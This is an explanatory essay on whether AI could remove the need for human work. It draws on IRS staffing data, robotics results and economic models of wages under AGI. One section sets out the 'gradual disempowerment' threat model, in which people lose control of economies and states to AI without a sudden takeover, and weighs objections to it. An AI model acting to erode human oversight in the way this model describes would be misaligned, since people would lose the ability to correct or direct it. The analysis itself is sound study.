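# Can AI remove the need for human work, and how would we measure it?

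## What does it mean for a society to need people?

Economies and governments have always depended on human work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of that work, and researchers disagree about whether it could eventually do all of it. People still have a task advantage in some kinds of work, meaning they do it better, more cheaply or more reliably than AI, but that advantage is shrinking. This raises the questions of whether the need for people could disappear altogether, and how anyone could tell that a firm, an industry or a state was able to run without them. The answers depend on what "needing people" means, and a tax office is a good first example.

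### What people supply to a tax office

The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shrank from about 102,000 employees shortly before the 2025 filing season to about 74,000 when the 2026 season opened, a fall of 27%. By mid-April 2026 it had still processed about 139 million individual returns, slightly more than a year earlier. These figures come from the *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the agency and credits technology above all. Taxpayers filed about 98% of the returns electronically, and automated systems, largely conventional software rather than AI, handled most of them without human involvement.

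Staff supplied the rest. Programmers had the skill to write more than 100 tax law changes into the agency's systems within months of their becoming law. Clerks did physical work, such as handling paper returns and typing them in. Employees used judgment on returns that the software could not finish processing. IRS systems suspended about 14.2 million returns, roughly one in ten. A mismatch between a name and a Social Security number, for example, may point to fraud or to a newly married taxpayer who signed with a spouse's surname. Employees also have authority, for example to agree to a payment plan with somebody who cannot pay in full.

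They can also learn about a person's circumstances by asking. The IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027* (2026), an official summary of the Advocate's report, gives an example of what goes wrong without such local knowledge. The agency sent about 4 million notices about missing or incorrect bank details, and told the recipients to log on to online accounts that most taxpayers do not have.

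Help from a person at the IRS became harder to get. Telephone staff answered 21% of 48.1 million calls, down from 25% the year before. On the line for taxpayers whose returns the IRS had held back on suspicion of identity theft, they answered only 19%. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for a resolution, though such delays began before the cuts. Managers' response to the shortage is perhaps better evidence of need than any of these figures. According to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the IRS moved 1,173 employees involuntarily into taxpayer services to work as telephone representatives or managers. More than half of them came from senior grades.

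This was not a clean experiment. Most of the people who left had accepted offers to resign or retire, so the departures were not concentrated in the jobs that software could best take over. The agency also had to handle a major new law and rapid changes of leadership in the same year. The season's figures also don't show the effect of losing about a third of the revenue agents, who audit individuals and businesses, because missed audits don't delay refunds.

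### Tasks, jobs and functions

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as checking the arithmetic on a tax return. A job is the set of tasks that an employer gives to one person. A societal function is a result that many jobs, machines and rules produce together and that other people rely on, such as collecting taxes.

If software takes over 19 of a tax examiner's 20 tasks, leaving only decisions on contested cases, the tax office will need far fewer examiners. It will still need some to decide those cases, and it will also need people to do work that was never among the examiner's tasks, such as repairing the software and rewriting it when the law changes. The share of tasks that machines have taken over therefore indicates how much labour a function uses, but not whether it could do without any. The economist Pascual Restrepo makes a related distinction for whole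 economies, between "bottleneck" work, which must expand for growth to continue unhindered, and work that merely adds value.

How much a society needs people depends largely on whether machines substitute for their work or complement it. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one reduces the need for the other, as when electronic filing replaces clerks who type in paper returns. They are complements when each makes the other more useful. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an example of complements at the IRS. The agency had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, but one research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, and the auditors warned that the missing skills put the projects at risk.

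Economists also distinguish two senses of being "better" at something. One is absolute advantage, which a producer has when it can make more of something than another producer can with the same resources. An AI system that settles twice as many tax queries as a clerk, at the same cost, has an absolute advantage at this task.

A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less other output to make it than another producer would. A clerk who is half as productive as the AI at answering queries and a tenth as productive at audits has a comparative advantage in queries, despite being worse at both.

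### Four conditions that people often confuse

Claims that AI has made people unnecessary tend to confuse four conditions. One of these, wide use of AI, is the easiest to observe and the least informative. The IRS can run 126 AI projects and still rely entirely on its staff, and 61% of those projects were still in development.

AI may also do the work better than people do, meaning at higher quality or lower cost on a stated task. Ordinary software reached that point long ago on some tasks. Computers add up columns more reliably than any examiner, but the IRS kept employing examiners.

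Whether work could continue without people is a separate question from whether AI would do it better. An automated tax office might collect money for years while making mistakes that staff would have caught. Accordingly, the first of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's milestones for AI is the point at which a sector produces some output with nobody working in it. The answer also depends on whether one counts people working elsewhere, since a tax office with no staff of its own would still need the people who keep the power on and make the computer chips. Only what some writers call self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died, would need no people at all.

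Finally, people may no longer control the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which humans stay numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but lose any practical ability to set objectives, challenge decisions or change the arrangements under which AI operates. It defines this disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that ability. A person can have either work or control without the other. For example, a pensioner who does no work can still sell their shares in a managed fund, while a conscript works hard without making any of the decisions.

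### The gradual disempowerment argument

Someone who would gladly stop working may wonder why it matters whether institutions still need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, answer that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, so that a society which can run without its people is likely to slip out of their control. By gradual disempowerment they mean a loss of human influence that comes about piecemeal, with no sudden takeover by AI. The argument has six steps:

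1. Economies, states and cultures at present broadly produce what people want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the plain fact that these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
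4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system spreads to others, since economic power can buy political influence, which in turn yields more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not be able to secure even their own survival.

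The second step is original, and the rest depends on it. In the economy, people are both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received around 60% of that output for over a century. Firms make coffee for people because people have money, and people have money mainly because they can do useful work.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need led to inclusive institutions, because a state that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police, who can refuse orders, and officials everywhere have some discretion in applying the law. The closest thing to a test of the idea is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenues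 instead of taxes and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but rentier states still rely on human soldiers and officials, so they show only what happens when a state needs its citizens less as taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines left these ties intact because the machines mostly complemented human thought. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides what to calculate and why. AI increasingly makes that decision too, which makes it a substitute for human thought. The ties can break without anyone intending it, because a firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in its army or planning offices may fall behind a rival that has replaced them.

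Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics to detect the process early. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still follow it. Most of these measure how much AI does. An economy could show heavy use of AI on all of them and still stop functioning within a week if its technicians stayed at home. Kulveit and colleagues also list as unsolved questions how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie.

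Later work has only begun to fill the gap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that the field lacks a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models, looking for what it calls situational disempowerment, which is less permanent and less pervasive than the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe. It links the two through competition, arguing that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that departs from human values, more and more of the economy's important work will depart from those values. Data on individual users cannot establish whether institutions would still function without people.

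### Could people keep control without working?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this type show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, and that all the feedback in them makes matters worse. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path may branch, stall or reverse. This seems right as a criticism of the forecast, but it is weaker as a criticism of the mechanism. Resistance often works by withholding something that others need, such as labour in a strike or taxes in a revolt, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account AI would remove that leverage. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest early on, while employers and governments still depend on the people who are resisting.

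A deeper objection is that people can keep control through law and ownership even if nobody needs their labour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper, argues that if wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and by default the owners are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among cheaply copied systems might push those wages down to little more than running costs, and governments could tax the rest. The notes add that the people who formally run states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing power, and that these people are few enough to coordinate.

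The notes concede that most citizens could lose out badly, since a state that does not need their work has less reason to look after them. But they argue that this would concentrate power in a few people rather than disempower everyone. Their guess is that, if AI reliably does what it is meant to do, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

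Defenders of the original argument doubt that ownership is so secure. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge accepts that humanity might live as rentiers on the output of an AI economy, but not that a competitive economy would lead there by default. Millidge cites the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This precedent only partly supports the argument, because the entrepreneurs were human too. Property also depends on courts and police, and if these fail, a person with no wage to fall back on has much more to lose. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would make people rely even more on the state, and that a government that hands out the proceeds of AI gains leverage over the citizens who receive them, just when it has stopped depending on their taxes.

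The objection succeeds against the strongest version of the argument. People could still control a society that no longer needed anyone's work, and rentier states have human rulers. But the objection does not refute the claim that most people would lose a source of influence they now have without trying.

Whether even the owners would be safe depends on how well a formal title protects someone who contributes nothing. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends it. English monarchs did not give up that say easily. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne in contests with Parliament, which suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing power and resist. Both kings had soldiers, but many of James's officers defected in 1688.

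## Is there any task that AI could never do as well as a person?

The gradual disempowerment argument assumes that AI could eventually do the work and thinking that institutions need from people. That would be false if machines could never do some essential task. Nobody has identified such a task, and there is a general argument that none exists. But people may keep some kinds of work for other reasons, such as the cost of the machines, customers' wishes or the law.

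### The argument that no task is safe

The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever people do at work, they do with a brain and a body, which are physical systems.
2. A machine can in principle reproduce what a physical system does, either by copying its workings or by getting the same result in another way.
3. Therefore, for any task that a person can do, some possible machine could do it at least as well.

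Someone who believes the mind is not physical will reject the first step. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that it is physical, but argues that the brain relies on processes no computer could simulate. If Penrose is right, digital computers might never match people at some tasks. A machine built to use the same processes still could, so the conclusion would hold for machines in general, though perhaps not for AI that runs on digital computers.

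Rough estimates suggest that computing power is not what holds AI back. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation in an artificial neural network, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to a single H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. By the age of 30 a person has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning everything they know took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Training leading AI systems already takes more operations than that, and far more data. Erdil infers that where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. The estimate could be badly off if synapses do more than this simple picture allows, and it leaves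 out the body.

The argument does not show that the machine would be affordable, that it would arrive this century, or that anyone would want to build it. In Cotra and Lee's published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are far from building one that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. If only a few dozen people in the world restore a certain kind of church organ, perhaps nobody will ever bother to automate their work.

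### Dexterity and touch

Manual work is probably the most popular candidate for a lasting human advantage. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement, which became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that abstract thought was "a new trick", whereas animals had been refining perception and movement for up to a billion years, and people find walking easy only because they inherit the results.

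Erdil adds that a skill's age does not fully explain how hard it is to automate, because communication is also old and computers are much better at it than people. A skill should resist automation if it is old and being good at it always helped animals survive and reproduce. Evolution has probably not perfected skills at which the best people are far better than typical ones, such as mathematics, so AI should master these sooner. In December 2024 Erdil therefore expected AI to automate much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, which looks right so far.

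The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from January 2026, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks therefore seem to show that what is easy for one is hard for the other. The essay also warns against taking comfort from the paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance improved sharply around 2012, thanks to ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

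Even if the paradox holds, it only predicts the order in which AI will master skills. Evolution took a very long time to produce hands, but engineers do not have to work the way evolution does.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a more specific case for doubt in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory film in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

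Brooks mainly argues that AI lacks data on touch. AI learned to handle speech, images and text partly because people had already developed ways to capture, store and transmit them, but nobody has done the same for touch. Tesla and Figure were training their humanoid robots on videos of people at work, which do not record the forces those people felt. In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the gap "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

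One reply is that robots don't need human touch if they have other senses. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentions an analogy with self-driving cars, whose cameras are worse than eyes in some ways but which also have radar and laser sensors. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. The match film partly supports this, because the woman eventually lit the match using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. But a worker who took four times as long to do everything would not keep a factory job.

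Robot hands are also gaining a sense of touch. Pei's (2026) survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, lists a hand from Xiaomi with 1,500 touch-sensing points, under a tenth of the human number. In some hands, a tiny camera inside a soft fingertip records how the surface deforms. More sensors may not always be necessary, since one hand kept 93% of its performance when researchers cut its sensors from 92 to 21. However, Pei also finds that sensors vary so much between hands that touch data from one are hard to reuse on another, which partly supports Brooks's complaint.

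Results from 2026 show that general-purpose AI models can now control robots directly, though clumsily. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated robot on 42 tasks, without any further training. It succeeded in 22% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 specialised robot systems on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19%. Astra did well on tasks where the hard part was understanding what to do. For example, it succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging the largest possible number, while every specialised system succeeded in less than 5%. But it never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, which the best specialised system did 59% of the time.

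In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each attempt could use at most 40 actions, and models got partial credit for the steps they completed. The best average score was 48.4%, and on most tasks few attempts fully succeeded. But the record score had been doubling about every 54 days. This trend covers only July to October 2026, and it must soon slow down because no score can exceed 100%. The best rate rose from 12 to 54 completed steps an hour, and the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38, though no single model was both the fastest and the cheapest.

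The bowls show how a robot can work around a missing sense. Their walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had pinched a bowl or nothing. The stronger models checked whether they had a bowl by trying to lift it, while the weaker ones often misread the gripper and wasted actions on grasping bowls they already held.

For robot hands, wear may be a bigger obstacle than skill. According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and manufacturers rate their leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000. At those ratings, a hand would last one or two months, though Pei cautions that the ratings may not reflect real loads. Some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Price is less of a problem than it was. A hand with 22 independently driven joints now sells for about $6,500, while an older research model costs more than $100,000.

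People clearly have an advantage at much manual work today and may keep it for years, but none of this evidence suggests that they will keep it forever. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows that workers could keep a lasting share of national income if computing power stopped growing or if machines could never do some essential physical task. The model assumes that such a task exists but does not identify one.

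### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook might have the same difficulty.

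Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons why AI may learn to do work that seems beyond it. AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train systems on that work using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Future AI may also be good enough at learning in general to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error.

The replies seem right that AI could acquire tacit knowledge, since the specialists themselves must have learned much of it through practice. They are less convincing about how slow and expensive that practice would be. A computer can play millions of games of chess overnight, but a mistake in a chip factory can ruin an expensive batch and may take weeks to show up. But once an AI has learned the job, a company can copy it instead of training each new engineer from scratch.

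Robots are beginning to learn skills from people who could not easily write them down. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Agilink had a master of Suzhou embroidery, Fu Xianghong, train its robot hand to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch. GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, needs less teaching and can attempt a new task after watching one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds (Li, 2026, *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*). Such a short demonstration can work because the model has already learned how to grip things from a huge amount of data about people using their hands.

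Showing a model an example of a task doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single example of each task, its overall success rate fell. Astra did sometimes correct its own mistakes during an attempt, which is closer to the trial and error Cotra has in mind.

### Work that is hard to check

Learning by trial requires some way to tell whether a trial succeeded. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of human work on this requirement. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) Economists used to divide work into routine tasks, which machines could take over, and non-routine tasks, which they could not. The paper instead divides work by whether people can measure the result. In this theory, AI can learn any task with a measurable result, however prestigious or creative the task is.

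One economic model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, meaning checking that the AI did what people wanted. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. In early uses of AI, such as chatbots and short pieces of code, a person could check the result in seconds. AI might write a ten-year investment plan just as cheaply, but no one can be sure the plan was good until the ten years are up.

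The gap between what AI can do and what people can feasibly check therefore widens. Firms have an incentive to use unchecked work because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues conclude that growth will depend on people who can verify AI's work and take responsibility for it. They also expect people to settle conflicts between values and to work on problems where nobody has useful data yet.

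Catalini and colleagues call all three roles precarious. People become experts by doing routine work when they are young, so a firm that automates its junior jobs saves money now but may have nobody able to check the AI in 20 years. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but it is too early to see a shortage of senior experts. Existing experts also have good reason to sell what they know as training data, which helps AI replace them. Better simulations of the world may also leave fewer problems where AI has nothing to learn from.

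AI could check the work of other AI, so that people would not have to. Catalini and colleagues argue that this gives false confidence, because two systems trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors. Their argument justifies caution at present, but it gives little reason to think that verification will always need people. Human experts also share blind spots, because they learned from the same textbooks. Developers could train the checker differently from the system it checks, or use tests that require no judgment, as software does when it verifies a mathematical proof step by step.

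Verification can involve decisions that are harder to delegate to AI because people's role in them doesn't depend on being good at the task. For example, an AI might predict better than a family could whether they will decide to move an elderly parent into a care home, but its prediction wouldn't count as the family's decision.

### Goods that need a human maker

Cars have been able to outrun any sprinter for more than a century, but people still watch sprinters because they want to see which person is fastest. Whether a machine could do a sprinter's job therefore depends on how we define the job. A machine can easily cover 100 metres in under ten seconds, but no improvement in engineering would let it win a race between people, because it is not a person.

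In such cases the machine has all the skills the task requires, and people keep the work because buyers prefer a person. Care includes some work of this kind and some that depends only on skill. A patient needs someone or something to lift them and to notice when they are getting worse, and a machine might do both better than a nurse. They may also want company from somebody who understands what it is like to be ill. Some patients will accept a convincing imitation of that company, while others will mind that it is an imitation.

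Catalini and colleagues expect more of the economy to move towards goods that depend on status and human connection, but they offer little evidence of how much people will pay for them. Chess gives some idea. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and a free phone program can now beat any grandmaster, yet the 2024 world championship match between two humans had a $2.5 million prize fund. Similarly, a ticket to a major concert often costs as much as several months' subscription to a service that streams nearly all recorded music.

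These cases show that the demand is real and can last for decades after machines become better than people, but they do not show that it could employ many people, since only a few chess players earn a good living from tournaments. They also do not isolate what buyers are paying for, because people go to concerts partly for the crowd and the night out. *ABBA Voyage*, a London show that opened in 2022, has drawn large audiences to see digital versions of the band, although it also has live musicians and songs that people wrote. A better test would offer buyers the same service from a person and from a machine at different prices, and count how many paid extra for the person once the novelty had worn off.

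Demand for work done by people also depends on buyers knowing that a person did it. If AI can write a condolence letter that passes for a friend's, the letter loses value even when the friend wrote it, because the recipient can't be sure. Writing and recorded music are exposed to this problem, while sport is fairly safe because the audience can see the athletes.

### Roles that only a person may hold

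The right to vote doesn't depend on skill at choosing governments. In most countries, people can vote at 18 but not at 17, however well informed they are. An AI that chose governments better than people do would therefore not gain a vote. Similarly, an AI might predict an appeal court's ruling more accurately than the trial judge does, but its prediction would not be legally binding.

Some laws reserve roles for people. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects on them. Religions have similar rules. A Catholic Mass needs an ordained priest, so a machine could not celebrate one even if it could recite the whole service.

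There are good reasons for some of these rules. When an engineer signs a bridge design, the public has someone to sue or prosecute if the bridge falls down, which gives the engineer a reason to be careful. It is hard to see what punishing an AI would achieve. But an AI company or an insurer could take on some of the liability. Lawmakers have also extended legal status beyond human beings before. Companies can own property and be sued, though people still have to act for them.

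A person can also remain legally necessary for a task after AI has taken over the work. A judge who signs whatever the AI drafts, for example, contributes only the signature the law requires. Erdil expects a milder version of this in company management, with people staying in senior posts for social and legal reasons while AI does a growing share of the work.

### Four kinds of limit

The candidates for a lasting human advantage face AI with different kinds of limit, and several of them involve more than one.

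| Kind of limit | What keeps people in the work | Main examples | Could further AI progress remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | No existing machine can do it well enough | Delicate work with unfamiliar objects; some tacit knowledge | Yes, and no known principle prevents it |
| Cost | A machine could do it, but people are cheaper or last longer | Robot hands in constant use; learning by trial in a chip factory; checking long projects | Largely, if AI also makes hardware and testing cheaper |
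| Preference | Buyers want a person | Competitive sport, live performance, some care | Not directly, though tastes may change and imitations may fool buyers |
| Permission | Law or custom recognises only a person | Judge, voter, legal signatory, priest | No, but it may put pressure on people to change the rules |

Much of the work that a society cannot do without, such as repairing power lines and making computer chips, still needs people because AI cannot do it or costs too much. AI progress is most likely to remove these two limits. People's preference for human workers is more durable, but much of the work it protects, such as professional sport, is work that a country could survive without. Rules also reserve some essential roles for people, who will keep them for as long as the rule-makers want.

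## If AI were better at everything, would human work still be needed?

Even if AI and robots could do every task better than a person, people might still have jobs, because there would not be enough machines to do everything at once. Economists disagree about how well those jobs would pay. Whether the economy would suffer much if people stopped doing them is a separate question.

### Bread, wine and comparative advantage

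On a hypothetical island, 100 workers and 20 AI-controlled machines produce only bread and wine. In a day, a worker can make 10 loaves or 5 bottles, and a machine can make 100 loaves or 20 bottles. The machines have an absolute advantage in both.

But the island gives up two loaves for each bottle a worker makes and five for each bottle a machine makes. People therefore have a comparative advantage in wine, and the island does best if they make all of it. If one machine moved from bread to wine and four workers moved from wine to bread, the machine would make the 20 bottles the workers had made, but the island would lose 100 loaves and gain only 40.

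The workers' wages depend on the price of wine. Suppose everyone spends half their income on each good. The machines make 2,000 loaves and the workers make 500 bottles, so a bottle sells for four loaves and a worker earns 20 loaves a day. Before the machines arrived, a bottle cost two loaves and a worker earned 10.

If the number of machines grows, wine at first becomes more expensive and wages rise with it. Once a bottle costs five loaves, a machine's owner can earn as much from wine as from bread. If the price rises further, owners switch more machines to wine, which brings the price back down. Wages therefore stop rising at 25 loaves a day, the daily earnings of the quarter of a machine needed to replace one worker.

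| Machines | Price of a bottle (loaves) | Daily wage (loaves) | Workers' share of income | Output lost if all workers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 50% | 55% |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 25 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

With 1,000 machines, every worker still has a job and earns two and a half times as much bread as before the machines came. But the workers make less than 5% of the wine, and the island would lose little if they all stopped working.

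Adding more machines never pushes the wage below 25 loaves in this example, but improving them can. If each machine could make 40 bottles a day instead of 20, an eighth of a machine could replace a worker, and the wage would fall to 12.5 loaves.

### The cost of replacing a worker

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives a general version of this ceiling. Where people and AI are perfect substitutes, the hourly wage cannot exceed

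λ × k × r

where λ is the number of hours of AI work that match one hour of human work, k is the computing that an hour of AI work uses, and r is the price of renting that computing. If people cost more than this, employers use only AI. If people cost less, employers hire only people. Employers use both only when the costs are equal.

Zhu illustrates the formula with prices from 2024 and 2025, when renting an H100 chip cost about $2 an hour. If one chip can do skilled office work as fast and as well as a person, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Other assumptions give ceilings of $1 to $10 an hour for leading models and 5 to 20 cents an hour for small models doing simple tasks. These figures rest on guesses about how much computing the work needs. The ceiling applies only to work that AI can fully take over, so a paralegal who also deals with anxious clients can still charge more for that part of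 the job.

Computing might also become more expensive as AI finds better uses for it. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted 2026), the economist Noah Smith gives the example of computing power that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200, but it still makes sense to see the human doctor, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work. Smith argues that comparative advantage would persist however much computing power there is, because a richer society will bid up the price of AI's best uses.

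The island example supports Smith's claim that jobs can survive, but not the further hope that their pay will keep rising. Wages there stop rising because extra machines go into bread and wine in the same proportions as before, so each machine earns the same amount. For wages to keep rising, people would have to keep finding more valuable uses for computing faster than companies build new chips.

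### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning from two goods to all the work in an economy. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the computing spent on it, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of labour. For example, if it takes 5 units of computing to replace an hour of bookkeeping, then 10 hours of labour and 50 units of computing together produce 20 hours' worth. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the work at all. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work together, and doubling every one of them doubles output.

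Restrepo then assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how Restrepo defines AGI, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. "Computing" here includes the energy and equipment needed for physical work. Restrepo assumes that enough computing could make up for even a therapist's human touch, though perhaps at great expense.

Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Restrepo suggests producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit of it stay bounded. Restrepo's suggested examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.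 Including judges is debatable, given how much business depends on enforceable contracts, but the lists are only illustrative.

To see why AI ends up doing bottleneck work, suppose only people maintain the power grid. The rest of the economy keeps growing as computing does, but the number of people is limited, so maintenance cannot keep up. Because maintenance is a bottleneck, the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. Eventually that hour is worth more than anything else the computing needed to automate it could produce, and somebody automates the work. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck.

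This is consistent with the principle that people and AI should specialise, because one side can specialise completely while the other does some of everything. On the island, people made only wine and the machines made both goods. In slides on the model, Restrepo responds to the apparent contradiction by asking what good a world with an abundance of bread and no wine would be.

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a worker adds exactly as much to it as the computing that would replace them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

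Y = A × (Q + R)

where Q is now all the computing in the economy, R is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Each worker is paid A times the computing needed to replace them. The labour share is therefore R/(Q + R), which tends to zero because Q keeps growing and R doesn't. The island's workers are worth 25 machines, so with 1,000 machines their share is 25/1,025, or 2.4%.

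Restrepo's own figures suggest that this limit could be far away. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much computing a job needs, since a pocket calculator does long division with far fewer operations than a person.

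### Jobs that outlast the need for them

In Restrepo's model, people may keep some supplementary work permanently because the computing power AI would need to do it is more valuable when used for other work. These jobs are stable, but their wages don't grow, because employers would automate the work if pay rose above the cost of the computing that could replace the workers.

Average wages can still end up higher than they were before AI. In his proof, Restrepo imagines sending a representative 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce things the old way. They would produce 1% of what the old economy did. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had been earning, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximize total output,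 so the move can't increase it. Workers as a group must therefore earn at least as much as they did before AI.

The result is about total wages, so some people could still lose badly. It also starts from an economy with no computing, while today's wages already reflect decades of automation, so the proof does not rule out a fall from their current level.

Workers could earn a comfortable wage even if society didn't need their work. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

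### Which assumptions matter

In a response published in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether AI could replace all work, since no amount of computing can substitute for an athlete. But they show that this matters little for growth. AI only has to do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing, and sport is probably not one it needs to do.

The assumption that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs matters much more. Thompson and colleagues point out that materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if AI did all the work. Scarce resources also undermine the argument about wages. Workers in the zone without AI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources.

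Smith uses horses as an example of what could go wrong. Horses could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but the urban land for their stables and the labor of looking after them had more profitable uses. AI could similarly make energy so expensive that people could not afford food, though Smith expects most governments to prevent this. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI considers it highly plausible that wages would eventually fall too low to live on, because investment cannot create more land.

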